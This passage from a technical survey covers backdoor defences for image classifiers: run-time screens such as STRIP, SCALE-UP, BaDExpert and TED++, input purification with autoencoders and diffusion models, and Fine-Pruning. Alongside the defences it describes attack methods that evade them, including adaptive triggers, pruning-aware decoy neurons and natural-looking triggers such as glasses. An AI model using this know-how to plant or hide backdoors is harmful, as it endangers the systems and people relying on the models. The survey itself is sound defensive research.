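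STRIP did less well in later tests. In *BaDExpert*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2023) tested it against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and found an average AUROC of 0.70. The AUROC was only 0.47 against the Blended attack, whose success rate fell only from 91.9 to 83.9 per cent. Gao and colleagues had caught almost every input with a patch that was 90 per cent transparent, so a good result on one faint trigger does not guarantee a good result on another.

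### SCALE-UP: multiplying the pixel values

The screen that Guo and colleagues designed needs only the predicted label. It multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 in turn, cuts off values above the permitted maximum, and counts how often the label stays the same. If $C(x)$ is the predicted label and $S$ is the set of multipliers, the score is

$$\mathrm{SPC}(x) = \frac{|\{n \in S : C(n \cdot x) = C(x)\}|}{|S|}$$

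Most clean images turn into bright blotches and lose their label, while triggered images tend to keep the attacker's label. An image that keeps its label on four of the five copies scores 0.8, and the screen rejects it if the threshold is below 0.8. Clean images from some classes also tend to keep their labels, so a second version uses 100 clean images per class to correct for differences between classes. Guo and colleagues offer a proof that triggered images should be stable, but it covers only a simplified model in the limit where poisoned examples are as numerous as clean ones, so the case for the test is mainly empirical.

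SCALE-UP's average AUROC across six attacks on CIFAR-10 was 0.928 without clean data and 0.933 with it. It reached 0.92 or more on WaNet and on the hidden-bit-string attack, where STRIP did no better than guessing. Other groups have not matched these figures. Xie and colleagues measured 0.66 on WaNet and 0.72 on the bit-string attack. When they counted each rejected clean image as an error, SCALE-UP lowered clean accuracy from 93.2 to 77.6 per cent on average.

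SCALE-UP depends on how the system prepares its inputs. *STEP* found that it did no better than chance on audio, because audio models usually rescale each recording to a standard volume, which undoes the multiplication. STRIP still detected simple audio triggers such as a fixed tone, with an AUROC of 0.9997. SCALE-UP's false positive rate also rises when the training data are unbalanced. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, applied it to MNIST training images and found a rate of 17.5 per cent when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, and 84.3 per cent when it was 100 times the size.

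*IBD-PSC* (2024) avoids the limit on pixel values by amplifying some of the network's parameters instead of the image, which requires access to the weights. It flags inputs on which the model stays confident. *Checkerboard* (2026) introduces a clean-label attack whose trigger escapes this defence. In that paper's CIFAR-10 tests, IBD-PSC flagged 2.7 per cent of triggered images and 5.15 per cent of clean ones, which is worse than flagging images at random.

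### BaDExpert: a model that keeps only the backdoor

Xie and colleagues compare the suspect model with a damaged copy. They deliberately mislabel a small set of clean images and train the copy on them with a low learning rate. The copy soon loses the ability to classify ordinary images, but it still responds to the trigger because none of the mislabelled images contain it. An input is suspicious if the original model and this "backdoor expert" give it the same label.

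A second copy, trained on the same images with correct labels, sharpens the comparison because this training tends to weaken the backdoor and preserve the normal behaviour. Let $\tilde{y}$ be the original model's label for $x$, and let $q_{\text{clean}}$ and $q_{\text{expert}}$ be the probabilities that the two copies give to that label. The screen rejects $x$ when

$$\frac{q_{\text{clean}}(\tilde{y} \mid x)}{q_{\text{expert}}(\tilde{y} \mid x)} \le \alpha$$

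Suppose the original model labels a clean photograph "cat". If the correctly trained copy gives "cat" a probability of 0.90 and the expert gives it 0.05, the ratio is 18. For a triggered photograph labelled "dog", the copy might give "dog" a probability of 0.10 and the expert might give it 0.95, so the ratio is about 0.1.

BaDExpert needs the model's weights and a labelled clean reference set, which had 2,000 images in the main experiments. With 200 images, the AUROC against Blended fell from about 0.99 to 0.90. Across the twelve CIFAR-10 attacks, the average AUROC was 0.99, the attack success rate fell from 97.2 to 5.1 per cent, and clean accuracy fell by 0.9 points. The input-aware attack remained the most successful, at 16.3 per cent. The comparison works only while the backdoor is intact in the original model, which is one reason repairing the model first can weaken a screen.

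Xie and colleagues also attacked their own screen by optimising the run-time trigger so that the expert responds to it as little as possible. The screen's AUROC dropped to 0.87, but the new trigger worked less reliably, with an ASR of 73.5 per cent before any defence.

### TED++: following an input through the layers

A triggered cat that the model labels "dog" may resemble other cats in the early layers and dogs only in the later ones. A screen called TED looks for this change. At each layer $\ell$, it sorts the clean reference images by how close their activations are to those of the input, and records the position of the first one that belongs to the predicted class $c$:

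$$R_\ell(x) = \min\{k : y(v_{(k)}) = c\}$$

Here $v_{(k)}$ is the $k$th closest reference image and $y(v_{(k)})$ is its label. A clean dog image should have low ranks throughout, while the triggered cat image should have high ranks until the network moves it towards the dogs.

TED needs many reference images to work well. With only a few, a triggered input can be far from every clean image at some layer and still have a dog as its nearest neighbour. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a check on distance. It estimates how far a normal input should be from its own class, based on the spacing of nearby clean activations, and gives any input beyond that distance the worst possible rank.

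With five reference images for each of ten classes, the worst rank is 50. In a hypothetical four-layer network, a clean dog might have ranks of 3, 1, 2 and 1. The triggered cat might have ranks of 12, 7, 1 and 1 under TED, but its third rank would be 50 under TED++ if it were too far from the dogs at that layer. TED++ then fits a linear model to the rank sequences of clean images and rejects inputs whose sequences the model reproduces poorly.

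To use TED++, the defender needs access to every layer and at least two labelled clean images per class. Over nine attacks on CIFAR-10, TED++ had an average AUROC of 0.97 with five images per class and 0.95 with two, compared with 0.83 and 0.69 for TED. On Tiny-ImageNet, TED++ averaged 0.89 over four attacks.

### Input-specific triggers and source-specific backdoors

Le and colleagues compared five screens on the same attacked models. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10, with five reference images per class for TED and TED++. TaCT is a *source-specific* attack, whose trigger works only on images from classes the attacker chose. SSDT is source-specific and also varies its trigger from image to image.

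| Screen | BadNets | WaNet | Adap-Blend | Input-aware | TaCT | SSDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| IBD-PSC | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| TED | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| TED++ | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The figures depend a good deal on the set-up. STRIP scored only 0.64 on BadNets here, but 0.99 in the tests by Guo et al. and Xie et al.

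Making a trigger input-specific is not enough to defeat STRIP, which blends other pictures over the suspect image and so leaves the trigger on the image it was made for. The input-aware attack's conspicuous pattern usually survives the blending, but WaNet's slight warping does not. STRIP also missed the input-specific triggers in *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), because it could not distinguish the entropies of triggered images from those of clean ones.

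Source-specific backdoors are a more basic problem for STRIP. The attacker also puts the trigger on images from outside the chosen source classes but leaves their labels correct, so the model learns to respond to the trigger only when it appears with the features of a source class. Blending in another picture disturbs those features, so the prediction varies as it would for a clean image. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP does not detect these backdoors. In their example, the trigger worked on 98.2 per cent of images from the seven source classes, but on fewer than 20 per cent of images of ships and trucks.

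BaDExpert and TED++ do better because neither relies on the trigger overriding a blended picture. Xie and colleagues report that BaDExpert reached an AUROC of 0.975 against TaCT and 0.996 against Adap-Blend, which had evaded all three filters in the experiments by Qi and colleagues. This suggests that a screen can catch attacks that a filter misses, although the screen and the filters were tested in separate experiments.

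Attackers can adapt to layer-based screens as well. In *TED-LaST*, Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) show that the Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch attacks can hide the change that TED is meant to detect. Their revised version of TED gives more weight to the layers that best separate the classes, and its F1 score was above 0.85 against every adaptive attack they tried. The F1 score combines the share of triggered inputs caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

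### Setting the threshold

The AUROC summarises a screen's performance over all thresholds, but the defender must choose one, usually without any triggered inputs to test it on. STRIP's threshold gives the intended false positive rate only if clean scores are normally distributed. *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) offers a rule for setting the threshold that does not assume a particular distribution.

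The defender computes the scores of $n$ images in a clean reference set, with higher scores meaning more suspicious. They then choose the highest false positive rate they will accept, $\alpha$, and the risk they will take that the true rate is higher, $\delta$. If $\hat{F}(\lambda)$ is the share of reference scores at or below $\lambda$, the threshold is the value of $\lambda$ for which

$$\hat{F}(\lambda) = 1 - \alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

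The square root is a safety margin, in case the reference images happen to have lower scores than clean inputs in general. With 1,000 reference images and $\delta$ at 5 per cent, the margin is 0.043. A defender who wants a false positive rate of at most 10 per cent sets the threshold so that only 57 of the 1,000 reference images score above it, instead of 100. There is then at least a 95 per cent chance that the true rate is no more than 10 per cent.

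The guarantee applies only when $\alpha$ is larger than the margin, so 1,000 images are too few to certify a rate below about 4.3 per cent, and certifying a rate of 1 per cent requires about 18,400 images. The clean inputs at run time must also come from the same distribution as the reference set, so a new camera or a change of season could invalidate the guarantee.

The rule does not limit the miss rate. A screen that gave every input a random score could satisfy the same guarantee and catch almost nothing. Xian and colleagues point out that no one can prove how many triggered inputs a screen will catch without assuming something about those inputs. Their score measures how far an input's representation is from the average clean one, after allowing for how clean representations normally vary. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was at least 0.92 against all ten attacks, but on traffic signs it fell to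 0.71 against TaCT.

### False alarms when triggers are rare

Even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than catches. Suppose a system receives a million inputs, 100 of which carry a trigger, and uses the decision trees from 2017. They caught 99.8 per cent of triggers and wrongly flagged 12.2 per cent of clean inputs:

$$999{,}900 \times 0.122 \approx 122{,}000 \text{ false alarms}, \qquad 100 \times 0.998 \approx 100 \text{ catches}$$

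Only about one alarm in 1,200 would be real. A screen with a false positive rate of 1 per cent would still raise about 10,000 false alarms, or 100 for each trigger it caught. For half of the alarms to be real, the rate would have to be about 0.01 per cent.

Such a low rate is hard to verify. Xian and colleagues' rule would need more than 180 million reference images to certify it with the same 5 per cent risk. A defender who fixes the threshold first and then tests it on fresh clean images needs far fewer, because 30,000 images without a false alarm would support a rate below 0.01 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. That is still 15 times as many images as BaDExpert used for reference. The experiments above tested STRIP at false positive rates of 0.5 per cent or more, so they do not show how many triggers it would catch at 0.01 per cent.

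### What to do with a rejected input

The simplest response to a flagged input is to refuse to classify it. This may be acceptable for a face-recognition lock, whose user can try again or enter a code, but a car's control system must still choose whether to stop when the classifier rejects an image of a stop sign. An attacker could also make the system unavailable by putting triggers on signs to cause refusals. Sending flagged inputs to a person avoids some of these problems, but only if there are few enough for someone to check.

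A defence can also remove the suspicious part of an image and classify the image again. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes an early example, Februus, which cuts out suspicious regions and fills them in to match their surroundings. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, do this with access only to the model's predictions and without clean reference images. Their method, TRIM, divides the image into regions and fills them in one at a time. If filling in a region changes the predicted label, TRIM marks that region as suspicious. It then fills in all the marked regions of the original image together and uses the model's prediction for the resulting image.

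This makes a false alarm less harmful, because a clean image with a small region filled in may still get the right label. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report an ASR as low as 1.16 per cent and clean accuracy as high as 87.87 per cent. TRIM skips large regions to avoid erasing the main object, so it could also skip a large trigger. When an image contains two triggers, filling in the weaker one may not change the label, so TRIM can miss it.

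Rejected inputs can also help the defender investigate the model. A single alarm is weak evidence when most alarms are false, but a run of rejected images that the model gave the same label could reveal the attacker's target class. The defender could then look for a shared pattern in those images, or stop using the model until it has been repaired.

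## Reconstructing inputs with autoencoders and image transforms

Reconstructing every input avoids refusals, but the altered copy must lose the trigger without losing the content that the model needs.

### How an autoencoder loses a trigger

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder $E$ compresses an image $x$ into a short list of numbers, called the bottleneck, and the decoder $D$ redraws the image from that list. The defender trains both on clean images to minimise the average reconstruction error:

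$$\min_{E,D}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert D(E(x_i)) - x_i \rVert^2$$

The autoencoder's bottleneck is too small to hold every detail of an image, so training favours the patterns most useful for reconstructing clean images. The autoencoder does not learn to encode a trigger that never appeared in those images, and the decoder tends to draw what clean images usually show in that place.

Suppose images have only three pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. In the clean images, the first two pixels are nearly always equal and the third is always black. An autoencoder with one number in its bottleneck can store the average $z$ of the first two pixels and redraw the image as $(z, z, 0)$.

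| Image | Input | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical clean image | (0.6, 0.6, 0) | (0.6, 0.6, 0) | 0 |
| Trigger that lights the third pixel | (0.6, 0.6, 1) | (0.6, 0.6, 0) | 1 |
| Trigger that brightens the first two pixels | (0.9, 0.9, 0) | (0.9, 0.9, 0) | 0 |
| Unusual clean image | (0.8, 0.4, 0) | (0.6, 0.6, 0) | 0.08 |

The autoencoder erases the lit pixel but keeps the brightening, because a brighter image is still a normal one. It also removes the unusual clean image's contrast, which the classifier may have needed. A second number in the bottleneck would preserve the contrast, but it would also preserve a trigger that changed the contrast.

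Real networks fail in the same two ways. *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering* (Do, Harikumar and colleagues, ECCV 2022) tested several filter architectures on CIFAR-10. One compressed each image from 3,072 values to 256. It cut the attack success rate to between 3.5 and 14.5 per cent, depending on the attack, but reduced clean accuracy by 33 to 41 percentage points. Another had skip connections, which carry details straight from the encoder to the decoder, bypassing the bottleneck. It hardly changed clean accuracy, but the attack success rate stayed at 99 per cent or more.

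### Autoencoders against moving triggers

A defender can use an autoencoder without knowing where the trigger is or what it looks like, which should help when both keep changing. Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) tested this on their own attack in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. A generator network, trained together with the classifier, generates a new patch each time for the attacker's chosen label, and the attacker places it at one of several locations. The attack succeeded on almost every triggered image.

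On MNIST, the autoencoder stopped the attack and reduced clean accuracy by less than 1 per cent. This agrees with the 2017 result on printed fours, which are also digits. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 4.8 per cent and the attack's success by 25 per cent, so about three-quarters of the triggers still worked. Salem and colleagues attribute the difference to the detail in photographs, which makes both clean and triggered images harder to reconstruct.

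They also suggest rejecting an input if it is too far from its reconstruction, but leave this to future work. In the three-pixel example, a distance threshold of 0.5 would catch the lit pixel, but no threshold could catch the brightening without also rejecting the unusual clean image. Rejecting inputs by distance would also turn the autoencoder into a screen, with the same problem of false alarms when triggers are rare.

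### Variational and Adversarial Input Filtering

Do and colleagues improve the autoencoder by training it with the help of the suspect classifier. The defender has the classifier $C$ and a labelled clean reference set, which for CIFAR-10 contained 7,000 images. The filter $F$ turns each image $x$ with label $y$ into a filtered image $F(x)$. Its basic loss has two terms:

$$L_{\text{IF}}(x, y) = -\log p_C(y \mid F(x)) + \lambda_1 \lVert F(x) - x \rVert$$

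The first term is small when the classifier gives the filtered image its correct label, so the filter learns to preserve the features the classifier needs. The second term is the ordinary reconstruction error. Training with the first term requires gradients from the classifier, so a defender who can only send queries cannot use the method as designed.

*Variational Input Filtering* (VIF) uses a variational autoencoder. For each image, the encoder produces a probability distribution $q_F(z \mid x)$ over the bottleneck values $z$ instead of one fixed list, and the decoder works from a random sample. The loss adds a penalty for any departure from a standard normal distribution $p(z)$:

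$$L_{\text{VIF}} = L_{\text{IF}} + \lambda_2\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_F(z \mid x)\,\Vert\, p(z)\big)$$

If the encoder gave every image exactly the distribution $p(z)$, the bottleneck would contain no information about the image and the penalty would be zero. Encoding any detail makes the penalty larger, so a detail is worth keeping only if it reduces the other two terms by more. More precisely, the average penalty is equal to

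$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(q_F(z)\,\Vert\, p(z)\big) + I(x, z)$$

where $q_F(z)$ is the distribution of bottleneck values over all images and $I(x,z)$ is the mutual information between the image and those values. A small $\lambda_2$ lets both the content and the trigger through, and a large one removes both. Do and colleagues found that 0.003 worked best.

VIF discards detail without knowing which details are dangerous. *Adversarial Input Filtering* (AIF) instead trains the filter against a second network, the generator $G$, which tries to produce triggers that survive filtering. The generator takes random noise and a target class $k$, and outputs a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$. These turn a clean image into a synthetic triggered one:

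$$\tilde{x} = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot p$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The generator minimises

$$L_G = -\log p_C(k \mid \tilde{x}) - \lambda_3 \log p_C(k \mid F(\tilde{x})) + \lambda_0 \max(\lVert m \rVert - \delta, 0)$$

The first two terms reward a trigger that makes the classifier choose $k$ both before and after filtering, and the last penalises a large mask. The filter minimises

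$$L_{\text{AIF}} = L_{\text{IF}}(x, y) - \lambda_4 \log p_C(y \mid F(\tilde{x})) + \lambda_5 \lVert F(\tilde{x}) - x \rVert$$

The added terms reward the filter for restoring the correct label and for making the filtered image resemble the original clean image $x$, not the triggered $\tilde{x}$. Training alternates between the two networks. Do and colleagues also had to set a hard limit on the mask's size, because without it the generator defeated the filter by making ever larger triggers.

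The generator resembles trigger inversion, but it does not have to find the attacker's real trigger. Do and colleagues tried four ways to recover the input-aware attack's triggers and all failed, but a filter trained on synthetic triggers still removed most of the real ones.

They tested the filters on five attacks, each with a poisoning rate of 10 per cent:

- BadNet+ uses 20 different random patches, each with its own position.
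- Noise-BI+ blends one of several random noise images into the whole picture at a strength of 10 per cent.
- Image-BI+ does the same with five real pictures, chosen for colourful, repetitive patterns such as sweets or crayons.
- The input-aware attack and WaNet are the two attacks by Nguyen and Tran described earlier.

The table gives the main results on CIFAR-10. In each cell, the first number is the remaining ASR (%) and the second is the fall in clean accuracy (percentage points). Before filtering, every attack had an ASR above 99%.

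| Attack | Reconstruction error only | With the label term ($L_{\text{IF}}$) | VIF | AIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet+ | 2.7 / 4.2 | 2.3 / 4.2 | 2.5 / 7.7 | 2.4 / 5.6 |
| Noise-BI+ | 0.8 / 3.6 | 1.0 / 3.3 | 1.2 / 6.4 | 1.1 / 4.9 |
| Image-BI+ | 35.9 / 4.3 | 37.5 / 4.8 | 10.5 / 7.5 | 2.0 / 5.2 |
| Input-aware | 20.5 / 5.2 | 16.4 / 4.5 | 3.1 / 7.7 | 5.3 / 5.3 |
| WaNet | 34.9 / 5.4 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 4.0 / 8.0 | 1.2 / 4.3 |

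A plain autoencoder was enough against patches and noise. The label term made the largest difference against WaNet, and only VIF and AIF worked well against blended pictures. AIF generally reduced accuracy less than VIF did, although VIF is simpler to train. On GTSRB, AIF kept ASR to at most 7.5 per cent and reduced clean accuracy by no more than 0.13 points.

The filters did worse in some other tests. On MNIST, when the attacker's target depended on the true class, the input-aware attack still had an ASR of 63.6 per cent after VIF and 23.9 per cent after AIF. On CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the ASR for the same kind of attack never exceeded 7 per cent after either filter. Using a smaller reference set also hurt performance. With 350 CIFAR-10 images instead of 7,000, and the same number of training steps, the input-aware attack had an ASR of 13.0 per cent after AIF and 4.7 per cent after VIF, but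 VIF reduced clean accuracy by 11.3 points.

### Filtering-then-Contrasting

Always using the filtered image lowers accuracy even when there is no attack. *Filtering-then-Contrasting* therefore runs the classifier twice, once on the original image and once on the filtered copy. The system returns the original label if the two labels agree; otherwise it treats the image as triggered and rejects it. Suppose a sticker makes the model label a stop sign "speed limit". If the filter removes the sticker, the model labels the filtered copy "stop", and the system rejects the image.

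With AIF as the filter, this rule missed between 0.9 and 5.9 per cent of triggered CIFAR-10 images, depending on the attack, and rejected 8 to 9 per cent of clean ones. On GTSRB, it missed at most 7.9 per cent of triggered images and rejected only 0.4 to 0.6 per cent of clean ones. Do and colleagues also ran STRIP on their CIFAR-10 models at a false positive rate of 10 per cent, and it missed at least 96 per cent of the triggers from WaNet, image-BI+ and the input-aware attack. The input-aware result is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.99 that Le and colleagues measured for STRIP.

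Do and colleagues say that false positives affect only throughput and not accuracy, but they are counting a rejected clean image as harmless. The whole saving comes from being able to reject inputs. If the system instead returned the filtered image's label whenever it differed from the original image's label, its output would be identical to always using the filtered image.

Refusal is more useful when the trigger destroys so much of the image that no filter can restore it. Do and colleagues enlarged the BadNet+ patches to 23 by 23 pixels, about half of a CIFAR-10 image. VIF still kept the attack success rate to 7.2 per cent, but the model rarely labelled the triggered images correctly, and its accuracy on them was 78 points lower than its usual accuracy on clean images. Comparing the model's labels before and after filtering detected 93 per cent of the triggered images, with a false positive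 rate of 14 per cent.

### Flipping, shrinking and padding

Some reconstruction methods need no training. A model trained on images with a patch always in the same corner may not respond when the patch moves. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) found in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* that moving a small square by two or three pixels cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100 per cent to below 50 per cent.

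The defender does not know where the trigger is, so Li and colleagues transform the whole image. One defence flips it from left to right. The other, ShrinkPad, shrinks the image by a few pixels and restores its size by adding a black border of random width on each side. A 32×32 image shrunk to 28×28 can sit in 25 positions. Neither method needs clean data or access to the model.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34 classifier, ShrinkPad reduced the ASR of BadNets from 100 to 1.5 per cent and clean accuracy from 94.1 to 91.4 per cent. An autoencoder reduced the ASR to 2.7 per cent but lowered clean accuracy further, to 87.5 per cent. Flipping stopped BadNets and lowered accuracy by only half a point, but it did not stop a clean-label attack with a symmetrical trigger, whose ASR stayed at 98.8 per cent.

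An attacker can prepare for these transforms by applying them at random to the poisoned images before training. The ASR of BadNets was then 100 per cent under both flipping and ShrinkPad, and no attack in the experiment fell below 86 per cent. The prepared backdoor also worked on a few photographs of printed images taken from different distances, while the ordinary one failed on them. An attacker who wants a trigger to work in front of a camera therefore has a reason to train this way even if they don't expect the defender to use ShrinkPad.

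The moving triggers of Salem and colleagues resist transforms for a similar reason. After the images were flipped, ASRs were still 89 to 93 per cent. Shrinking each image to 16 by 16 pixels and enlarging it again reduced ASRs to between 57 and 67 per cent, but also lowered clean accuracy by more than 15 per cent.

### Restoring images with generative models

Stronger alterations remove more triggers but also more of the image's content, so later methods use large pretrained image models to restore that content. Researchers call this *purification*. The defender does not have to train a filter for each dataset, and most of these methods treat the classifier as a black box.

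Masked autoencoders learn to fill in hidden parts of an image. *Mask and Restore* (2023) introduces BDMAE, which uses one to find and redraw suspicious regions, relying only on the classifier's predicted labels. The method covers only triggers confined to a small area of the image. Diffusion models learn to turn noisy images into clean ones in many small steps. A purifier can blur the input or add noise to try to break the trigger, then use the diffusion model to restore the image.

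The strength of the damage is difficult to set. *ODPure* (2026), a study of object detection, argues that a fixed strength is either too weak to neutralise the trigger or strong enough to destroy sharp edges and textures. Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *SemPurify*, guide the restoration with a description of the original image. Their method works in three steps:

1. A pretrained image-tagging model extracts a list of tags, such as "church", "clock" and "sky", together with a more detailed numerical representation.
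2. A blur or similar transform damages the trigger.
3. A text-to-image diffusion model restores the blurred picture, using the tags and the representation as guides.

Yu and colleagues compared SemPurify with five other defences. The table gives averages over five attacks, each with a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. *Recovered accuracy* is the share of triggered images that the model labels correctly after purification. The last two columns give the computing resources used on an Nvidia A100 processor, measured on 50 images of 256 by 256 pixels.

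| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | Recovered accuracy (%) | Seconds per image | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 86.2 | 89.9 | 18.8 | – | – |
| ShrinkPad | 77.8 | 20.3 | 58.5 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| BDMAE (masked autoencoder) | 80.7 | 35.7 | 44.8 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| ZIP (blur, then diffusion) | 81.3 | 6.6 | 78.8 | 1.04 | 1.6 |
| DataElixir (detection and diffusion) | 86.3 | 34.4 | 55.7 | 15.3 | 1.6 |
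| SampDetox (weak, then strong noise) | 85.7 | 29.4 | 59.1 | 12.2 | 1.7 |
| SemPurify | 83.7 | 3.2 | 82.6 | 0.51 | 5.8 |

SemPurify gives the best protection here and is faster than the other diffusion methods, but it takes about 100 times as long as ShrinkPad. Its half a second per image may be acceptable for checking an uploaded photograph, but a camera that records 30 frames a second allows only 0.03 seconds for each frame.

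The averages include some complete failures. DataElixir and SampDetox left ASRs of about 97 per cent against the Blended attack on Imagenette. DataElixir purifies only the images it flags as suspicious, which protects its clean accuracy but lets undetected triggers through. BDMAE's outputs were usually the most similar to its inputs, partly because it often left the trigger in place, so similarity to the input is not evidence that an output is safe. On GTSRB, SampDetox reduced the average ASR to 5.3 per cent but also cut clean accuracy from 98.1 to 51.9 per cent.

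Results also differ between research groups. Against the Blended attack on ten ImageNet classes, ZIP left an ASR of 4.6 per cent in tests by Yu and colleagues and 88.1 per cent in tests by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy. The two groups used different classifiers and poisoning rates, and each reported the best overall results for its own method. A defender should therefore test a purifier on the model it will protect before relying on a published figure.

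TRIM, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's method, fills in only suspicious regions of an image, but it can still remove too much. In one test with a printed-style patch, the model's clean accuracy was 79.1 per cent without a defence, 78.5 per cent when TRIM considered a small share of the regions for removal, and 38.2 per cent when it considered a much larger share. The ASR rose from 3.6 to 12.1 per cent, so removing more did not improve protection either. TRIM took about seven seconds per image with diffusion-based filling. For small images, it uses a much simpler method that fills a region in 0.02 seconds.

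### Triggers that belong in the picture

Reconstruction works best when the trigger looks unlike the images the reconstruction model was trained on. An attacker can choose a trigger that resembles them, such as glasses in a face-recognition system. Many clean training images show people wearing glasses, so erasing them would increase the autoencoder's reconstruction error. It should therefore learn to reproduce them, just as the three-pixel autoencoder preserved the brightening.

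The closest controlled evidence comes from the two blended attacks that Do and colleagues tested. Both mix a full-size picture into the image at 10 per cent strength, but one uses noise and the other photographs. With an autoencoder trained only on reconstruction error, the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 was 0.8 per cent for noise and 35.9 per cent for photographs. The figures were 0 and 52.6 per cent on GTSRB, and 25.6 and 73.6 per cent on the celebrity faces of CelebA. AIF lowered the figures for photographs to 2.0, 7.5 and 18.4 per cent respectively, presumably because its generator searches for patterns that influence the classifier, whether or not they look natural.

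Glasses are harder to defend against than a blended photograph because they are a normal object in a normal place. Flipping a face leaves them almost unchanged, as it did the symmetrical trigger. ShrinkPad moves them by a few pixels, but if the attacker poisons ordinary photographs, the glasses already vary in position and size, so the backdoor may tolerate the shift. SemPurify's tagging model might well list "glasses" among the picture's contents, and the diffusion model would then be instructed to redraw them. The redrawn pair could differ enough to disable a backdoor tied to one particular frame, but not one that responds to glasses in general.

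Yu and colleagues tested triggers with recognisable content by blending a cartoon character into each image. SemPurify reduced the attack success rate to 2.4 per cent on CIFAR-10, 5.3 per cent on GTSRB and 6.1 per cent on Imagenette. With BDMAE, the rate was still 97 per cent or more on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. But a faint cartoon is still out of place in a photograph of a church, so this only partly tests the problem that glasses pose.

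Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy come closer with VSSC, an attack whose trigger is meaningful image content and varies between images. On ten ImageNet classes, TRIM reduced its ASR from 91.6 to 5.1 per cent, compared with 41.2 per cent for ZIP and 58.9 per cent for ShrinkPad. TRIM does better here because it checks whether removing a region changes the label, not whether the region looks normal. If the trigger were a pair of glasses, however, TRIM would have to invent the eyes behind them, and the model may need the real eyes to recognise the person. Removing the glasses might therefore stop an attacker from passing as someone else but also stop an honest user with the same glasses from logging in. To avoid that trade-off, the defender would have to leave the glasses in the image and change how the model responds to them.

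## Repairing the model by retraining, pruning and unlearning

A defender who has the model's weights can change how the model responds to a trigger. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) took a face-recognition network whose trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses and continued training it on clean photographs. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100 per cent to zero with no loss of clean accuracy. The same retraining lowered a traffic-sign detector's ASR only from 99.1 to 92.1 per cent.

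### Why clean training may leave a backdoor in place

Researchers call this further training *fine-tuning*. It adjusts the weights that affect the network's output on clean examples, so it can overwrite a backdoor that depends on the same weights, as retraining did with the printed fours in 2017. But backdoored networks often contain neurons that respond to the trigger and are inactive on clean images, and fine-tuning on clean data can hardly change those neurons.

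A typical neuron outputs $a = \max(0,\ w \cdot x + b)$, where $x$ is its input, $w$ its weights and $b$ its bias. The gradient of the loss $L$, which tells the training algorithm how to change the weights, is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\partial L}{\partial a}\, x & \text{if } w \cdot x + b > 0 \\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a neuron's only input is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent, with a weight of 5 and a bias of −1. The neuron outputs 4 for triggered images and 0 for clean ones. The weight's gradient is zero on every clean image, so retraining on any number of them would leave it at 5 unless the training method routinely shrinks all weights.

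Real backdoors are rarely this separate, and results vary widely. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, fine-tuned six backdoored networks for one pass through a sample of clean data. The ASR stayed above 93 per cent in the four networks with BadNets triggers, but dropped to 10.9 per cent and zero in the other two, whose triggers had been built around a few particular neurons. How a network was trained also matters. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, applied the same fine-tuning settings to BadNets models from two training set-ups, which differed in architecture and poisoning rate. The ASR fell to 5 per cent or less in all 11 models from one set-up, but in only one of eight from the other.

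### Fine-Pruning

If clean images leave the backdoor's neurons silent, a defender can look for silent neurons and remove them. The method that Liu and colleagues designed has three steps:

1. Run clean images through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit.
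3. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

When accuracy was allowed to fall by at most 4 points, pruning alone cut the ASR to zero for faces, 13 per cent for spoken digits and 35 per cent for traffic signs. An attacker who expects pruning can get round it by training a clean network, removing its quiet neurons, training the backdoor into those that remain, and then putting the quiet neurons back as decoys. The defender prunes the decoys first. Against this attack on the speech network, pruning brought the ASR down to 13 per cent only after accuracy had fallen by 55 points.

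However, the backdoor now occupies neurons that clean images activate, so fine-tuning can change them. The table gives the ASR (%) under both attacks.

| Network | Ordinary attack: no defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | Pruning-aware attack: no defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Speech | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0.0 |
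| Traffic signs | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

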